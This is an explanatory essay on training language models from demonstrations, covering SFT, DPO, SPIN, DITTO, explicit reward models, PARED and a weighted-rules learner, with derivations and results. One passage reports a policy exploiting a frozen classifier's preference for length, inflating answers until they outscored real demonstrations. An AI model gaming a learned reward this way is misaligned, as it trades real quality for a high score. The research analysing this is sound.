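Language models learn from demonstrations too. Developers first train a model to predict text from the internet. They then collect prompts with good answers and train the model to produce those answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each answer is a demonstration, and the choice set is every other text the writer could have produced. Since 2024, several research groups have turned these answers into preferences by assuming that each is better than what the model would have written.

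### A reward inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its token probabilities. SFT minimises

−E[log π(y | x)],

where the average is over the collected answers. This is behavioural cloning. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the minimum is reached when the model gives each answer as often as the writers do.

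SFT never compares a written answer with a particular alternative. Probabilities add up to one, so raising that answer's probability lowers the combined probability of all the others. The data do not determine which of them should lose the most.

Preference training does use alternatives. In its usual form, annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model r learns from their choices through the Bradley–Terry model, and reinforcement learning then maximises

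E[r(x, y)] − λ E[log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

The second term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the one that SFT produced. (Most papers call the weight λ "β", which in IRL is the rationality parameter.) The best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

This is softmax choice with 1/λ in place of β and each option weighted by its baseline probability, as in relative entropy IRL. Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible answer.

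*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, avoids both the sum and the separate reward model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a review of the mathematics, derive it by solving the last equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the two language models:

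−E log σ(λ log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model therefore acts as the reward. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, their rewards differ by λ log 4. With λ = 1, the implied probability that a person prefers y_w is 0.8. With λ = 0.1, it is only 0.53, so the model has to move much further from the reference to fit the same label.

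DPO trains on pairs of answers, but a set of demonstrations contains only one answer per prompt. The learner can sample a second answer from the model, then label the demonstration as preferred and the sample as rejected. Unlike the Atari clips that Ibarz and colleagues labelled in this way, the two answers respond to the same prompt.

As in other methods that learn from a sample of alternatives, DPO's loss barely constrains the probability of answers outside the pairs. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model assigns a probability of one half to each of the first two and zero to the third, and in the only labeled pair, the first is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has a probability of zero, even if nearly all of the remaining probability goes to the third. Reinforcement learning with the penalty would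 assign all the probability to the first.

### SPIN: the model against its previous version

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied the conversion repeatedly. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already been through SFT and repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the fine-tuning data.
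2. A copy of it trains on the DPO loss, with the dataset's answers as preferred, the sampled answers as rejected, and the current model as the reference.
3. The copy becomes the current model.

The SPIN paper describes its method as a game between two versions of the same model. The new version is trained to distinguish the human-written answers in the dataset from answers the old version generated. Adversarial imitation uses a separate classifier for this. SPIN uses the log-ratio of the probabilities that the new and old versions assign to an answer, so training the classifier also updates the model.

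Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the data. If the distributions match, the preferred and rejected answers are two draws from the same distribution, so the average difference between their scores is zero for any scoring rule. Because the loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is convex, its average is then at least log 2, its value at zero. The current model gives every answer a log-ratio of zero, so it already achieves this minimum and no change can improve on it. If the distributions differ, shifting a little probability towards answers that are more common in the data than in the model's output brings the loss below log 2, provided that the network can represent the shift.

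How fast the model gets there depends on λ. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, one round leads to

new probability ∝ old probability × (data probability / old probability)^(1/λ).

Suppose 60 per cent of the dataset's answers are short, compared with 50 per cent of the model's. With λ = 1, the model reaches 60 per cent in one round. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 69 per cent, returns to 50 in the next round and keeps alternating. With λ = 0.1, it writes short answers 98 per cent of the time after the first round and almost never after the second. The model stops changing only when it matches the data, but full optimisation in every round can prevent it from settling there, so in practice training has to stop well short of the minimum.

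The experiments used a model with seven billion parameters and 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over the rounds. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the same data either failed to improve the scores or lowered them. SPIN's results were comparable to those of a model trained with DPO on 62,000 additional preference labels.

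UltraChat's answers come from a commercial language model, as Zeng and colleagues note, so this tested a preference for one model's answers over another's. In an example pair from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The preferred answer notes a lack of current data and suggests buses, while the rejected one states that 55 per cent go by car. Nobody checked which answer was right before labelling them.

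### DITTO: a ranking from a handful of examples

SPIN needs thousands of demonstrations. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to write emails or articles the way one person does, using fewer than ten demonstrations. SFT overfits with so few demonstrations, and so does a loss that lowers the probability of every other output.

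Their method, DITTO, adds comparisons between versions of the model. It begins with a short round of SFT, and as training goes on it collects answers from successive versions. It then assumes the ranking

demonstrations ≥ latest version ≥ earlier versions ≥ first version.

In each DITTO training batch, 70 per cent of the comparisons are between a demonstration and an answer from the latest version of the model, 20 per cent are between a demonstration and an answer from an earlier version, and 10 per cent are between answers from a later and an earlier version. DITTO uses the DPO loss but, unlike SPIN, keeps the same reference model throughout, which stops the model from drifting far from its starting point.

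The last group of comparisons assumes that the model improves with training. Brown and colleagues made a similar assumption when they ranked demonstrations by time for T-REX. Shaikh and colleagues say they cannot guarantee improvement, but that their models tended to improve from one round to the next.

On collections of writing by individual authors, DITTO's win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the method's answer) was 11 percentage points higher than SFT's, 20 higher than SPIN's and 33 higher than that of a prompt containing the examples. All four methods used the same seven-billion-parameter model. DITTO's win rate was 18 points higher than that of GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt. In a second test, 16 people edited emails that GPT-4 had drafted, and the edited versions served as demonstrations. DITTO's win rate in this test was 12 points higher than SFT's and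 28 higher than that of prompts the participants wrote themselves. Shaikh and colleagues also found that people needed to provide about a tenth as many demonstrations as pairwise comparisons.

The assumption that a human-written answer is better than the model's own suits tasks where the aim is to write like a particular person. That person's own text is a reasonable definition of the best answer, and a generic answer from the model is worse.

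Shaikh and colleagues also argue that DITTO can do better than the demonstrator. They adapt a condition from Brown and colleagues' work on D-REX:

J\* − E_D[r] > λ KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) − λ KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref).

Here J\* is the highest achievable value of reward minus penalty, E_D[r] is the average reward of the demonstrations, π̂ is the trained model and KL is relative entropy. By the definition of π\*, J\* − λ KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) + λ KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) equals the trained model's average reward. The condition for the model to beat the demonstrator is therefore just that its average reward is higher. This condition also conflicts with DITTO's starting assumption that the demonstrator's policy has the highest possible average reward.

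### A separate reward model

SPIN and DITTO leave the reward inside the language model. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) proposed learning an explicit reward from the same demonstrations to improve on SFT. Zeng and colleagues set out the general form of this approach as an IRL problem: find the reward whose best policy, after the penalty for leaving the reference model, makes the demonstrations most probable. The learner alternates between two steps:

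1. Sample answers from the current model and train the reward model to score the demonstrations above them.
2. Train the language model by reinforcement learning on that reward, with the usual penalty.

This is the two-stage procedure for learning from human preferences, except that the model's own answers replace the rejected ones and the procedure repeats as the model changes. SPIN substitutes the log-ratio for the reward and merges the two stages.

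IRL has the same objective as SFT, except that the policy must be the best one for some reward. If the reward model can represent any function, this requirement excludes no policy whose outputs the reference model could also produce, because any such policy π is already the best one for the reward λ log(π / π_ref). In theory, IRL and SFT would therefore end at the same model given unlimited capacity and data. Any advantage of IRL must come from the limits of real networks and finite data.

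Zeng and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to have an advantage over SFT because it trains the model on its own text. In SFT, the model sees only prefixes of expert answers, so one bad token can lead it into text unlike anything in training. They cite an older result in which the error of behavioural cloning grows with the square of the task's length, and a newer one in which the error doesn't grow with length if training reaches the exact minimum of the SFT loss. Neural networks don't reach that minimum, and how much this matters is an open question.

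Their experiment started both methods from the same seven-billion-parameter model and used only UltraChat demonstrations. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Separate reward, round 1 | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
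| Separate reward, round 2 | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

The two methods were close after one round. The large difference comes from SPIN's second round, which left the model much worse than when it started. Chen and colleagues had found steady gains over successive rounds with a similar model, so this looks more like a failed run than the method's normal behaviour. Overshooting with a small λ is one possible cause.

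Zeng and colleagues also tested the rewards themselves on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The separate reward model picked the better answer more often than SPIN's log-ratio or the starting model's probabilities did. In another experiment, adding UltraChat demonstrations, paired with model answers, to a reward model's usual training on preference labels raised its accuracy from 71.2 to 72.6 per cent. The gain came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2 to 76.8 per cent, while accuracy on the harder chat questions fell slightly.

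On this evidence, training with a separate reward model works better than SPIN when enough computing power is available. It requires keeping a second network in memory and generating fresh samples throughout training. DITTO was designed to learn from a few examples by one person, a setting this comparison did not cover.

### PARED: a reward over eight features

A neural reward model can use any difference between the demonstrations and the language model's answers, and it is hard to tell which ones it has used. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, went back to a short list of features. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length.

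A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's own answers using these features, their squares and their products. The reward for an answer is the log of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase this reward, while the classifier keeps training on the model's newer answers. The classifier can do no better than chance once the averages of all these quantities are the same for the demonstrations and the model's answers. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method of matching feature expectations, extended to squares and products.

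The main experiment used a separate classifier for each of two audiences, adults and children. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, and the learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with the original Qwen's, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs where its verdict changed with the order. The table shows each trained model's win rate on the remaining pairs.

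| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstrations preferred to saved model answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

The third row is an important control because it uses two of PARED's features as the reward and ignores the demonstrations. Starting from the original model, the control did as well as PARED, so the demonstrations apparently added nothing beyond the researchers' choice of features. Likewise, Syed and Schapire's car drove equally well without a demonstrator. Starting from the SFT model, PARED was 12 points ahead of the control, so the demonstrations did help there, perhaps by showing how much of each feature is enough. PARED's lead over DPO was smaller, and their 95 per cent intervals overlap (83.0 to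 88.2 and 78.9 to 84.7).

With 500 demonstrations, PARED reached 64.6 per cent without SFT and 65.5 per cent with it, compared with 57.9 per cent for SFT alone. With another model, Gemma 3-4B, SFT alone reached 50.1 per cent and PARED after SFT reached 61.8 per cent, but reinforcement learning on the two scores reached 75.9 per cent. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen did better with PARED alone (71.7 per cent) than with PARED after SFT (66.6 per cent).

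A short list of features also makes mistakes easier to find. Wiliński and colleagues trained one classifier on the model's early answers and then stopped updating it. Its coefficients on length were positive. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, but the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 during reinforcement learning. By the end, the classifier nearly always rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the real demonstrations. The model won 58.1 per cent of comparisons, well below the win rate of the SFT model it had started from. When the researchers kept updating the classifier, answers stayed near 648 tokens.

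Removing length from the features worked almost as well. Without it, the frozen classifier gave a win rate of 83.7 per cent and the updated one 84.6. Starting from the original model, PARED did better without length (84.6 per cent) than with it (72.1). Much of the benefit of continual updating therefore came from correcting one badly chosen feature.

Wiliński and colleagues list other recent methods that learn from demonstrations and the model's own answers. RARO trains a critic on pairs of expert and model answers to teach reasoning without an automatic check of correctness. VARL uses such a check where one exists and adds a classifier for qualities the check does not measure. The classifier exploited length when given whole stories and was more stable when given summarised features. Energy-based fine-tuning uses no classifier and instead matches average features from the internal activations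 of a frozen language model.

### When the rejected answer is also correct

A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, but the dataset contains only one. If the model writes a different correct solution, all the methods that pair demonstrations with samples label it as worse than the human-written one. One such false label may do little harm, but the errors are all in favor of the human-written solution, so they will not average out with more data.

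Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this situation theoretically in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. The learner receives questions, each paired with one of its correct answers, and has to give any correct answer to new questions. It has a finite list R of candidate rules, one of which is true. Each rule specifies which answers to each question are correct. The learner knows nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

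Joshi and colleagues first show that maximising likelihood, as SFT does, can fail here. Suppose one rule accepts only short answers and another accepts both short and long ones. The demonstrator always gives short answers, which fits both rules. A policy that maximises the likelihood of these demonstrations copies the demonstrator on the training questions. On new questions it can give long answers, because the second rule allows them and they don't affect that likelihood. If the first rule is true, the policy may be wrong on almost every new question. The theorem shows that some likelihood-maximising policy fails, but training would not necessarily find that policy. A network that had seen only short answers would probably keep writing them.

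Their second example removes this freedom by assuming that the demonstrator picks evenly among correct answers, which is softmax choice with infinite β and ties broken at random. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. One rule accepts ten of them and the other accepts eleven, with only one answer in common, which the demonstrator in fact always gives. Each demonstration has probability 1/10 under the first rule and 1/11 under the second, so likelihood favours the first rule, and more strongly with every repetition. If the second rule is true, a learner that picks evenly among the first rule's answers is right only 10 per cent of the time, whereas repeating the demonstrated answer would always be right.

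Their alternative keeps a weight for each rule, starting at 1. For each question:

1. Give the answer with the largest total weight of rules that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstration, and remove every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or ten with 1,024 rules, even though nobody tells it whether its own answer was right. The proof tracks the total weight of the rules. The learner's answer had at least as much support as any other, including the demonstration, so step 3 adds no more weight than step 2 removes, and the total never rises above |R|. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. By comparison, a simple majority vote among the rules that still fit can make about |R|/2 mistakes.

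Suppose there are three possible rules for arithmetic questions: only a bare number is acceptable, only a worked solution is acceptable, or both are. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, so each type of answer has a total weight of 2, and the learner happens to give a bare number. The demonstration is a worked solution. The learner discards the first rule, doubles the second rule's weight to 2, and leaves the third's at 1. From then on it gives worked solutions. It never finds out whether a bare number would also have been acceptable, but it doesn't need to, because both remaining rules accept worked solutions.

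SPIN would also have moved the model towards worked solutions, but by treating an answer that gives only the number as worse than a worked one. Joshi and colleagues' learner gives more weight to rules under which its own answer was wrong, but keeps the rule under which its answer and the human's were both right.

For m demonstrations drawn at random, all of them correct, a version of this learner has an error rate of at most

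(16 log |R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 rules and 95 per cent confidence, about 15,500 demonstrations guarantee an error of 1 per cent. When the demonstrator sometimes falls short of the best answer, the learner still does nearly as well as the demonstrator, but the guarantee needs more data. The method is close to Syed and Schapire's game from 2007, with rules in place of features. It improves on their rate when the demonstrator is good.

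The learner uses its weights to separate the demonstrator from its own current policy, and does not recover the true reward. To guard against relying on the wrong rule, it does well under every rule that still fits the demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues argue that the true reward may be impossible to learn from demonstrations alone. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, any policy is perfect, but no amount of data on some questions reveals how the demonstrator would answer the others.

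No one has yet shown that this works for language models. As written, the algorithm stores a weight for every rule, and a reward network with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32N) rules. Joshi and colleagues suggest practical approximations may exist, but leave open which rules to include and whether the approach would beat SFT.

### Quality or style

In a set of pairs where the demonstration always wins, what does a flexible reward model learn? Wiliński and colleagues show that the best score ranks answers by

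log (probability that the demonstrator writes the answer / probability that the model writes it).

In this formula, quality affects an answer's score only to the extent that it distinguishes the demonstrators' answers from the model's. More accurate answers score higher if the demonstrators are more accurate than the model, but answers with fewer bullet points also score higher if the demonstrators use fewer of them, whether or not readers care about bullet points.

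The formula also applies when the model is already better than its demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators answer a type of question correctly 80 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent. A correct answer scores log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 and an incorrect one scores log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69, so the learned reward is higher for mistakes. One full round of SPIN with λ = 1 would lower the model's accuracy to 80 per cent. With λ = 0.5, it would fall to 64 per cent, below both the demonstrators and the original model. SFT would also lower the model's accuracy to 80 per cent, but no further.

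None of these experiments tested that case directly. Most of their demonstrations came from language models stronger than the one being trained, so it was usually safe to label the demonstration as better. Only DITTO used people's own writing, and matching their style was part of its goal.

Best-of-16 selection gives some evidence of how far the learned reward measures answer quality. Wiliński and colleagues trained PARED's classifiers to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. On new prompts, a random demonstration scored above a random model answer 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. They then had the classifiers choose the best of 16 answers that all came from GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen answer beat a random one in 54.1 per cent of decided comparisons for adults, which is within the margin of error of 50 per cent, and in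 62.7 per cent for children.

Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. Another explanation is that much of the difference between human and model answers has little to do with quality. The RewardBench results are more encouraging, since that benchmark also tests for the better answer rather than for who wrote it, and rewards learned from demonstrations did score higher on it.

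A learner can reduce the influence of authorship by making the preferred and rejected answers more alike. In a 2024 method called Inverse-RLignment, as Wiliński and colleagues describe it, the classifier compares the model's answers before and after supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes both sets of answers, although the fine-tuned version will have picked up some of the demonstrators' style. Someone who knows roughly how good the demonstrators are could instead specify a bound on their errors, as Kim and colleagues did in their arithmetic test.

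PARED's features let the designer check the learned preference more directly. If the demonstrations are less helpful than the model's answers, the classifier will tend to give more helpful answers lower scores, and the designer can see this in the coefficients before training begins. SPIN and DITTO learn the same kind of preference, but it is spread across billions of parameters, so the designer would have to test the finished model to find it.
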